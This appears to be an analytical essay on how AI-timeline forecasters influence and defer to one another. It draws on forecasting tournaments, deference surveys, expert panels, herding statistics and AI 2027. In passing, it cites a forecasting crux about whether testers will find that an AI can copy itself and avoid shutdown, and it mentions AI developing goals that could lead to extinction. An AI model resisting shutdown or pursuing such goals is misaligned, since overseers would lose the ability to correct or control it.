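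The two groups' movements are more alike in odds than in percentage points, where only the concerned group seems to have moved. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The groups converged somewhat, as the concerned group's odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' before the project to about 210 times afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, however, the concerned group closed only 5% of the gap and the sceptics 3%. Even this may overstate the effect of the arguments, because many participants attributed their changes to something else and the median in a group of eleven is the sixth person's forecast.

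Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so it is unlikely that they had simply misunderstood each other. Given the hours they put in, lack of effort is also a weaker explanation for their continued disagreement than it was in the first tournament. But the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, and people with views firm enough to qualify for one of the two camps are probably harder to persuade than most.

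The Institute looked for the source of the disagreement in four places:

- **Effort and understanding.** It found moderate evidence against this, for the reasons just given.
- **The next few years.** One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to close the gap by only about 1.2 points out of 22.7.
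- **The more distant future.** The camps disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.
- **General outlook.** The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

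Both camps thought it likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. A survey with only this question would have found almost perfect agreement. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450. The two camps gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. They mostly disagreed about what would happen once AI matched people at most mental work, and how quickly.

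### Which group was right about the next three years

Both projects are now dated. The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the expert panel that the Institute began in 2025 is a much better guide to current opinion. In May 2023 the Institute asked a few tournament participants whether the new systems had changed their minds, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly hadn't.

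By mid-2025, however, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
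| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had also expected the most expensive training run up to 2024 to cost $35 million. According to a leak that Astral Codex Ten mentions, OpenAI had already spent $63 million training GPT-4.

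The superforecasters would have done better on AI if they had moved at least a little toward the experts' forecasts, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters therefore didn't just expect every technology to develop slowly. Accuracy on the short-run questions also wasn't associated with any particular view about long-run risks, so the early results can't settle which group is right about 2100.

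The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. After months of discussion, people evidently still made different errors, which partly cancelled out. On AI, though, both groups erred in the same direction, as Todd found with later forecasts, and averaging can't correct a shared error.

### Strangers and colleagues

Participants in both projects knew roughly what the other side thought, sometimes for months, and kept their own forecasts. Arguments didn't readily persuade them either. Copying and exchanging reasons both seem to do little to bring opposed camps closer, at least over a few months, which helps explain how groups of AI forecasters can stay decades apart while reading the same reports.

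Agreement among colleagues differs from agreement in a tournament. Ines knows her friend, has some idea when to trust her, and can ask again next month. She may hear about an experiment that no outsider has seen, whereas the tournament's participants argued largely from published forecasts and familiar trends. She may also have arrived with no date of her own in mind, while the sceptics and the concerned had joined because they already held strong views. Someone in her position could be much easier to influence, either by good evidence or by a number that everyone in the office repeats. Either influence might also have narrowed the range of forecasts among superforecasters, who share a background and often know each other. To tell which, the organisers would have needed to record what each forecaster read just before revising, and whether she could give a new reason afterwards.

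In the smaller project, one of the most informative cruxes for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants had barely changed their views after eight weeks with their opponents, but they expected to change them if their peers did. They would be deferring to their peers unless they also learned their peers' reasons.

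## What researchers say about whom they defer to

In October 2022, Sam Clarke ran a short survey asking people whom they deferred to on AI timelines. He advertised it in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, the post where he suggested that everyone's timelines might come from the same ten or so people. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum responded. They named the three people they deferred to most, in order. They could also answer "inside view", meaning that they relied on their own independent impression.

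### Six popular answers

Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Respondents therefore named Cotra at least about four times as often as anyone outside the top six.

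Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same six answers stayed well ahead. The score doesn't measure how much weight people gave each choice, because Clarke didn't ask. Someone who gives 90% weight to her own view, 6% to Cotra's and 4% to Kokotajlo's would fill in the form the same way as someone who gives those views 35%, 33% and 32%.

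Some of the popular names may also amount to a single source. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with "Bioanchors", Cotra's report, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain. He grouped Yudkowsky with MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. In *AI timelines deference*, the data analyst, mccaffary, explains that people with highly correlated views had written reports together or repeatedly said similar things in public. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky's forecasts depended on similar assumptions, so a respondent who listed all three may have consulted fewer independent sources than she thought.

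Even forecasters in different groups may share assumptions. A commenter under *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) relayed the blogger nostalgebraist's complaint that a few starting assumptions largely determine the dates in both Cotra's report and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*. One is that computer chips will keep improving at their historical rate, and another is that AI could rapidly improve its own software. If the complaint is right, Cotra and Kokotajlo could make the same mistake without either deferring to the other.

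These forum users said they deferred less to Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers than Clarke expected. He thought this was good, because many of the surveyed researchers seemed to have inconsistent views and he saw little reason to expect people who build AI to be good at forecasting it. So the forum users were apparently not copying the best-known public averages, or at least did not think they were. But they may well have copied Cotra's report, which was also public.

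People may have had good reason to rely on Cotra's report. When the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the main timeline forecasts, its team found hers the most compelling "inside-view" model, one that reasons from how AI development works. Among forecasts based on judgment, the team preferred the one from Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. A commenter on Clarke's results pointed out that Epoch's team gave Samotsvety and Metaculus more weight than Clarke's respondents did, and gave Cotra less. Some of Cotra's popularity on the forums may have come from how often people heard her name, though Epoch's researchers could also have been wrong.

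### Ten sources, or fewer

Clarke's hypothesis had three parts: few people form independent impressions, most timelines come from a handful of people, and everyone treats everyone else's timeline as independent evidence. Many respondents answered "inside view", which counts against the first part if we take their answers at face value. The second part has more support, since five people accounted for so many of the answers, but Clarke found more variety further down the list than he had expected. He did not ask about the third part, which matters most for double counting.

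The variety of names may overstate the number of independent forecasts, because Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names were themselves deferring to the popular ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each adopt the date of one main source. Thirty rely on themselves, thirty on Cotra, and the other forty on twenty different people, two each. If all these sources are independent and equally accurate, the average of the hundred dates is as accurate as the average of about ten independent forecasts. (The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share.) Now suppose that everyone gives the same survey answers, but ten of the twenty minor sources and ten of the people who named themselves took their dates from Cotra. Her share is then 60%, and the average is equivalent to fewer than three independent forecasts.

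The answers also don't show how anyone influenced the respondents. A few respondents named a report, which they had presumably read or heard about. But a person who named Kokotajlo could have read his posts, had lunch with him, or heard his predicted date from a friend. Clarke concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he had thought. That may be true, but a list of names can't show that these people gained their influence through conversation.

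Clarke asked respondents only for names, not for their own dates, so he could not check whether people who named Cotra had dates close to hers. Even with those dates, the comparison would have been awkward, because one respondent remembered Cotra's date as "2040/2050", while Epoch AI gives the median of her report as 2052.

Nobody appears to have repeated Clarke's survey in 2025 or 2026. Newer surveys, such as a February 2026 survey of people working on existential risk, have asked respondents for their timelines rather than whom they defer to. Clarke's respondents answered shortly before ChatGPT came out and two and a half years before *AI 2027*, so his ranking is probably a poor guide to whom people defer to now.

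### Borrowed views that feel like one's own

Clarke had not expected so many people to answer "inside view", and wondered whether they did so because having one is cool. A commenter agreed, and said anonymity might not help, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. He suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

One respondent later had doubts of this kind. She couldn't remember whether she had written "inside view", but thought she might have, because she had been too eager to say she had one. She wrote that she actually had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from spending time with a group as from evaluating evidence. She knew roughly what Cotra and Kokotajlo had said, and felt that their dates had reached her through the people around her. She would have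 given those forecasts less weight if she had first come across them on her own.

Her account combines two of the routes to agreement, because the dates were public forecasts but seem to have influenced her mostly through conversation, as in the example where one of three researchers reads a report and the other two only talk to colleagues. She might have reported the result as her own view. She is one person recalling her state of mind months later, but she had nothing obvious to gain from admitting this, so she is more believable than someone who claims to have thought it all through.

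Emrik, who suspected in a comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that listeners use technical reasons as an excuse to defer, argued that such reasons are nearly always partly disguised testimony. For one thing, the listener may have picked the speaker because of his views. Emrik compared this to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of philosophers in general, probably in part because believers are more likely to take up the subject. A student who asked ten of them for their best arguments would hear many good reasons to believe, and might not realise that her choice of whom to ask had affected what she heard. Someone who asks ten people at an AI safety organisation when AGI will arrive is in a similar position.

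Clarke said he had often deferred in this way himself. But in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, he also wrote that being persuaded by someone's argument is not deference. This definition seems right but is hard to apply. One of his examples of clear reporting is a person who spends half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model, gets 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. The date is her own, and two decades earlier than the one in Cotra's report, but nearly all the reasoning is Cotra's. She could honestly have written either "inside view" or "Ajeya Cotra" on the survey form.

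People can also disagree about whether one of them has deferred. In a later argument on LessWrong, a critic of short timelines said that many people who hold them merely repeat sentences that someone else once had good reason to write. Another user objected that learning from other people's arguments is normal, and that he had thought about the ideas and checked whether they seemed true. The critic replied that you can recognize a borrowed view in conversation, because the person has no worked examples, open questions or sensible account of what would change their mind. That is a better test than asking people whether they deferred, but the critic thought short timelines were poorly supported, and he might have been too quick to judge their defenders' answers shallow.

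When people try to list their influences, the lists are messy. Emrik named one researcher whose arguments had moved him towards later dates, and two people who had moved him towards earlier ones, Yudkowsky and one other person. He had drawn on both conversation and tweets for the other person's views. He was partly guessing at all these people's reasons, and he thought he had probably forgotten some names. Evan Gaensbauer, who earlier recalled tracing a 2018 forecast back to Demis Hassabis, had spent a year asking people online whom they deferred to. Most didn't answer, and some said only that they had heard a lot of people say the same thing.

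Clarke's form also had no place to list people whom respondents react against. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller suggested that when a critic such as Gary Marcus says current methods can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously may become even more confident that it is coming soon. Miller called this anti-deference. If a group reacted this way, its members' views would become more alike because of the critic, though none of them would name him as someone they defer to.

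Another commenter, Aaron Mai, proposed a survey that relies less on people's memories. He would ask for someone's probability, show them another person's, and then ask again. He suggested comparing the new answer with the product of the two people's odds. If Ines starts at 2 to 1 and sees an expert's 3 to 1, she should move to 6 to 1, or 86%, which is higher than either original figure. This would double count their shared evidence if both had started from Cotra's report. Even then, the survey would measure how far people move when they see only a number.

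### Parties and published models

Private talk and published models don't always suggest the same timelines. In April 2025, tlevin, a commenter under Elmore's post, wrote that timeline models "sometimes imply longer timelines than the vibes" from AI companies and Bay Area house parties. This is an anecdote, and tlevin gave no dates and didn't name the models or companies. He was making a different point, that specific forecasts could help people stop feeling that the outcome is inevitable.

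If he was right, the people at those parties were not simply adopting the models' medians. They might have known about unpublished results that justified earlier dates. But they could equally have been copying each other, or have joined those companies because they already expected AGI soon. They could even have been copying a published report inaccurately. The year in the title of *AI 2027* is earlier than its lead author's median, so guests who remembered only the title would have given an earlier date than the forecast they were repeating.

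Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people keep discussing timelines because they want to have the "right" answer and because it feels like a game. She named Bay Area parties as one place where this happens too much. If she is right about the motive, guests have some reason to agree with each other as well as to be correct. But she may have less patience with these conversations than most people because her organisation's strategy doesn't depend on exact dates.

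### Guessing what colleagues think

To copy their colleagues, people need some idea of what those colleagues believe. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) tested how well experts knew each other's views. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Digital minds are a different subject from AGI, which most participants thought would come first. Each participant estimated the probability that digital minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their group. As with the tournament's reciprocal scoring, accurate guesses earned them more money.

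| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 points, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.01). The digital minds researchers' smaller error could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14). The forecasters guessed twice their group's actual median, but there were only seven of them.

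Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34% on average, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may only have had a rough idea of what experts in general would say, which happened to be correct for the philosophers, whose group Caviola and Saad call remarkably accurate.

It is not clear why the AI experts were so far off. Caviola and Saad suggest the experts may have believed they had special information, or thought other people were too conservative. They may also have forgotten that people who expect digital minds soon are more likely to take a survey about them. Or professional pressure may keep experts from saying publicly how soon they expect digital minds, so that everyone thinks expecting them soon is rarer than it is. The last explanation resembles the claim that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet about it.

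These errors count somewhat against the idea that the AI experts reached their probabilities by comparing numbers, since people who had done so should have known roughly what the others thought. However, the groups were survey categories whose members may never have met. People also discuss AGI dates far more than the arrival of digital minds, so AI forecasters probably know their colleagues' dates better than these experts knew one another's probabilities.

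Some participants said that other experts' AI timelines had informed their answers, and one cited an AI Impacts survey. Another started from a chance of 0.1% by 2030, taken from a paper by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. Caviola and Saad point out that Sebo and Long chose 0.1% to be generous to sceptics and thought the real chance was much higher. Someone who copied only the number would not know this.

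Misjudging colleagues' views can also keep a group's stated forecasts away from its members' private beliefs. Suppose everyone in Ines's office privately gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 but thinks the others give 32%. If each wants to state a forecast halfway between her own view and the office's, they will all say 41%, and each will conclude from the others' answers that they really are less confident than she is. If someone then runs an anonymous survey and announces a median of 50%, everyone can say 50% the next day. An outsider might look for a new model release to explain the sudden rise, although nobody in the office had learned anything new about AI.

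## What the record of published forecasts shows

Sam Clarke's respondents had to remember whom they deferred to and be willing to admit it. Published forecasts are dated, so anyone can check whose forecasts changed, when and in which direction. But the main series are forecasts of different things, which complicates the comparison.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the aim as finding out what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The other forecasts below come from AI Impacts, Metaculus, and Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland, who publish through the AI Futures Project.

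| Series | Milestone | Earlier 50% date | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (October 2023) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI Impacts, occupations | The same for every occupation | 2116 (October 2023) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | None | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |
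| LEAP superforecasters | As above | None | 2047, on the same condition (spring 2026) |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four set tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | Earlier than the latest date (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set, including assembling a model car | 2040 (October 2022) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
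| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | 2029 (early 2026) | Earlier (April 2026) |
| Lifland | As above | Early 2030s (early 2026) | Earlier (April 2026) |

The early 2026 dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and the latest Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions.

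Differences in definition explain less of the disagreement between AI Impacts and LEAP than one might expect. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, while LEAP asks about non-physical work alone and requires AI to do nine-tenths of it. LEAP's milestone should therefore come first, but its experts put it eight years after the AI Impacts date. Other wording may account for some of this gap, because AI Impacts asks when machines *could* do the work, whereas LEAP requires the AI to be on sale and most panellists to agree that it qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a second, apparently stricter definition in a footnote to the LEAP results: AI that outperforms the best humans, not just strong professionals, at the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

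### Thirteen years in one survey

AI Impacts' date for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then fell 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in the year before the 2023 survey, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely publicized. The surveyed researchers could have been reacting to the technology or to what other people were saying about it.

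Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates could not come forward as far, but one year out of ten is still a much smaller change than 13 years out of 38. It looks a little as if people picked up a general sense that AGI was near without changing their minds much about specific tasks. Another possibility is that they changed their minds about the hardest tasks, which matter most for a forecast about *every* task.

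One result suggests that they did not simply borrow a date. The survey team asked researchers how far their own field had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years they gave for all tasks when asked directly. They could hardly have copied their experience of their own field from a public forecast. (The projection is nowhere near the 93 years they gave for all occupations.)

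Question wording changed survey forecasts more than news did. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Anyone who copies "2047" from the 2023 survey is using a date that depends heavily on one choice of wording.

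In these surveys, the band around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but only because almost four times as many people took part. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band reflects greater certainty about the average, not convergence among individual researchers.

### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while in April 2026 the AI Futures authors moved their forecasts to earlier dates. If Metaculus users had simply been copying these authors' dates, the two forecasts should have moved in the same direction.

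This is fairly weak evidence against copying, because the milestones are so different. The Metaculus question depends on particular tests, so the expected date can slip because nobody runs them, even if users are increasingly impressed by AI. Its median was also 2028 in October 2022, while the median for the stronger question has since moved from 2040 to 2032. Comparing only the first and last months could also miss changes in between. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 when *AI 2027* came out to 2030 in early 2026, before he moved it earlier again. Metaculus users could have followed his move to a later date but not his move back.

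The AI Futures dates have also changed in meaning. Since mid-2026, the dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the authors were already making this assumption, although their documentation implied otherwise.

The authors also do not work independently of one another. One input to their model is how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed is growing. Kokotajlo's reading of surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested that it doubles about every 3.6 months. He used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that growth was slower. He had many reasons of his own for his final date, but their views influenced one of the numbers behind it, which nobody could tell from the date alone.

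LEAP has no second AGI date to compare with its first. The Institute's next two surveys, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects. But the Institute has repeated one question, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answer on a scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

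The gap between the two groups therefore halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. This could have happened because superforecasters copied the experts, or because they started out too sceptical and learned more from nine months of news. Members of the public hardly changed their answers over the same period (7.18 to 7.25), but they probably saw less AI news as well as fewer forecasts. Of the panellists who answered twice, 11% lowered their answer by more than a full point, which copying a rising consensus wouldn't explain but careless answering might.

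### Predicting what the other panellists will say

One question in LEAP's first survey caused a dispute that matters for anyone using its answers to study agreement. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

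Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 40% chance that progress will really be rapid. If it is, she expects 70% of panellists to say so, and if it isn't, she expects 10% of them to say so anyway. The share she should predict is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%.

Two forecasters can both predict that 34% of the panel will call progress rapid, one because they see a 34% chance of rapid progress that the whole panel would recognize, and the other because they are certain that progress will be borderline and the panel will split. The predicted share equals the probability of rapid progress only if everyone on the panel will agree about what happened.

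One of the report's authors defended the format because it lets the Forecasting Research Institute reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. But the Institute accepted the criticism of its wording. According to an update under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, both the post and the report now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The update gives much of the credit to a forum user called titotal.

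Even with the correct wording, such questions reward people for predicting a future consensus. Someone who is sure that progress will be rapid should answer 50% if they expect half the panel to deny it. Someone who is sure it will be slow should answer 20% if they expect a fifth of the panel to overestimate it. Their answers are only 30 points apart, although they disagree completely about AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's.

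The choice of scenarios may also have made the answers more similar. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. People who expected much less progress had no lower option, although the report's author replied that "best match" covered them too.

LEAP's AGI question has the same problem in a milder form. Panellists did give a probability this time, but it was the probability that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the others will take three years to accept it should answer 2038. Researchers do disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% thought AGI already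 existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to satisfy than LEAP's definition. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents.

### When forecasters agree with each other more than with the truth

Economists have much better data on herding among financial analysts, who forecast the profits of thousands of companies and soon find out whether they were right. Guedj and Bouchaud, in *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004), used forecasts from 1987 to 2004 for companies in the US, the EU, the UK and Japan. They compared how far the average forecast was from the actual result with how far the analysts were from each other:

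*φ* = typical error of the average forecast / typical spread among forecasters.

Guedj and Bouchaud call *φ* the herding ratio. It was about 7 in the EU, 10 for the large American companies in the S&P index, 20 in the UK and Japan, and 40 for all the American companies together. The paper also gives a range of 3 to 10, so the higher figures are best treated as rough. The analysts' forecasts a year ahead were about as accurate as assuming that profits would stay the same. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that independent analysts with such poor evidence should have made very different forecasts, and that only copying can explain why the forecasts were so similar.

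But shared errors can explain it too. Suppose, as in the example of the fifty forecasters, that everyone's errors have the same variance and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. In a large group, the squared error of the average is then about *r* times that variance, and the squared spread is 1 − *r* times it. So

*φ* ≈ √(*r* / (1 − *r*)).

A herding ratio of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between people's errors, and a ratio of 10 to a correlation of 0.99. The ratio is therefore just another way to express that correlation, and it doesn't identify the cause.

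Suppose twenty people who have never spoken to each other forecast when AI will pass some difficult test by extrapolating the same chart of past progress. Each person adjusts the chart's date using their own judgment, and their forecasts typically differ from the average by two years. Progress then slows for a reason none of them foresaw, and the chart's date turns out to be ten years too early. The ratio of error to spread is 10/2 = 5, although nobody copied anybody. Analysts could be in the same position when a recession begins or when a company misleads all of them at once. Guedj and Bouchaud mention over-optimistic information from companies as one possible reason for the analysts' optimism.

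Copying can also go undetected. If all twenty had copied a forecast that happened to be right, the error would have been tiny and the ratio could have been low.

Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, simulated forecasters who learn from experience whether to rely on their own information or on the average of their peers' forecasts. The ratio of forecast error to the spread of forecasts reached about 5 when the quality of forecasters' information varied most, which Gualdi and De Martino considered close to the figures for real analysts. But they squared the errors and the spread and used each individual's error, whereas Guedj and Bouchaud's ratio, *φ*, uses the error of the average forecast and squares neither quantity. Gualdi and De Martino's ratio therefore equals 1 + *φ*², and their 5 corresponds to a *φ* of only 2. Real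 analysts' forecasts were much closer together than that relative to their errors, so either the analysts copied more than the simulated forecasters or they shared errors that the model leaves out.

### Testing whether people hold back

In *Who Herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati devised a test that shared errors are much less likely to bias. An honest forecaster gives the middle of the range she thinks possible, so the outcome should fall above and below her forecast equally often. This should be true whether her forecast is above or below the consensus.

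Suppose the consensus date for some event is 2040. Ines has taken the consensus into account and still thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after 2034. If she says 2037 instead, perhaps to protect her reputation, the event is more likely than not to happen before the date she gave. This kind of shift can be detected from hundreds of outcomes, but not from one.

The test uses the average of two percentages:

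- how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high
- how often forecasts below the consensus turn out too low

One test averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high and the share of those below it that prove too low. An average of 50% suggests honest forecasts. A lower figure suggests that forecasters are shading their forecasts towards the consensus, and a higher one that they are exaggerating their differences from it. If an unexpected boom leaves 70% of outcomes above honest forecasts, only 30% of forecasts above the consensus are too high, but 70% of those below it are too low, so the average is still 50%.

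Using this test, Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, which is the opposite of herding. Gualdi and De Martino cite a 2006 study in which Krishnan, Lim and Zhou concluded that about 75% of analysts herded and only about 10% did the opposite. So economists can disagree about herding even when they have many forecasts and know all the outcomes.

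The test can miss copying in two ways that matter for AI timelines. It leaves out anyone who copies the consensus exactly, because their forecast is neither above nor below it. People who have all adopted the same mistaken report would pass if they sincerely believed it, because their published forecasts would match their beliefs.

Neither test can be run on AGI dates yet, since there is no outcome to compare the forecasts with. Even then, there will be only one outcome, so a large error might just be bad luck, whereas Guedj and Bouchaud could average over more than two thousand companies and many years. Researchers may also disagree about which year AGI arrived, which doesn't happen with company profits.

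### What can be checked already

Shorter-range AI forecasts do have outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in an online survey with the best scores AI achieved by the end of 2025. These are the four benchmarks scored in percentages:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high |
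| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 20 too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low |

The root-mean-square error is 12.3 points. A herding ratio of 10, the figure for analysts of large American companies, would require a typical spread of only about 1.2 points among the forecasters. They almost certainly disagreed more than that. On FrontierMath, the median among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model was below 24%, while the median for everyone was 40%. If the typical spread across the four benchmarks was ten points, the ratio would be about 1.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 and would still mean a lot of shared error.

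LEAP offers another example. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the error is at least 19 points, though 33% was only five problems out of fifteen. If the final score is 33%, a ratio of error to spread of 10 would require a typical spread below two points. The panel's forecasts for 2030 varied much more than that. The median expert expected 33% by then, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

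Forecasters of AI benchmarks probably agree less closely, relative to their errors, than financial analysts did. This counts against wholesale copying on these questions. But few people have a strong opinion about a programming benchmark before taking a survey, or hear their friends' predictions for it, so forecasters may well copy each other more on AGI.

*AI 2027* and the online survey shared one mistake in 2025, which was to predict too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Both groups may have extrapolated from the same burst of progress, since o3 had just raised the score from 55% to about 72%. The groups may also have overlapped, as the AI Futures Project mentions registering its own forecasts in 2025. Treating the two predictions as separate evidence without checking this would be double counting.

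### An event study of *AI 2027*

Another approach is to look at how forecasts changed after one public forecast suddenly reached many people, as *AI 2027* did after it came out on 3 April 2025. An event study would collect dated forecasts from the same people before and after publication, and compare how much readers and non-readers changed theirs. Suppose readers' average forecast moved from 2035 to 2031, and non-readers' from 2042 to 2040. Readers moved four years earlier and non-readers two, so the estimated effect of the report is two years. Nobody appears to have published a study like this on AI timelines.

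The timing would make this comparison hard to do well. About two weeks before *AI 2027* came out, METR published its measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and about two weeks after, OpenAI released o3. People who read long reports about AI probably also pay more attention to new models, so their forecasts might have moved further even without *AI 2027*. One check would be to repeat the comparison around an earlier model release, when no major forecast had just come out. If the people who later read *AI 2027* also moved two years further than the others then, the report probably made little difference.

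The direction of each person's move would reveal more than the average. Copying pulls people towards the published date from both sides, whereas news of faster progress should make nearly everyone earlier. Researchers could fit

change in date = *a* + *b* × (published date − previous date),

where *a* is the shift that everyone makes and *b* is the pull of the report. If *a* is −2 and *b* is 0.2, and the published date is 2028, someone at 2043 moves five years earlier. If copying is the only influence, *a* is zero, and someone who had said 2026 moves slightly later. The value of *b* should also be larger for readers than for non-readers. Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer a second time, so *b* will usually be above zero even if nobody copies.

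*AI 2027* would allow a test for careless copying, because the year in its title differs from Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028. Readers who moved their forecasts towards 2027 instead of 2028 probably took the date from the title.

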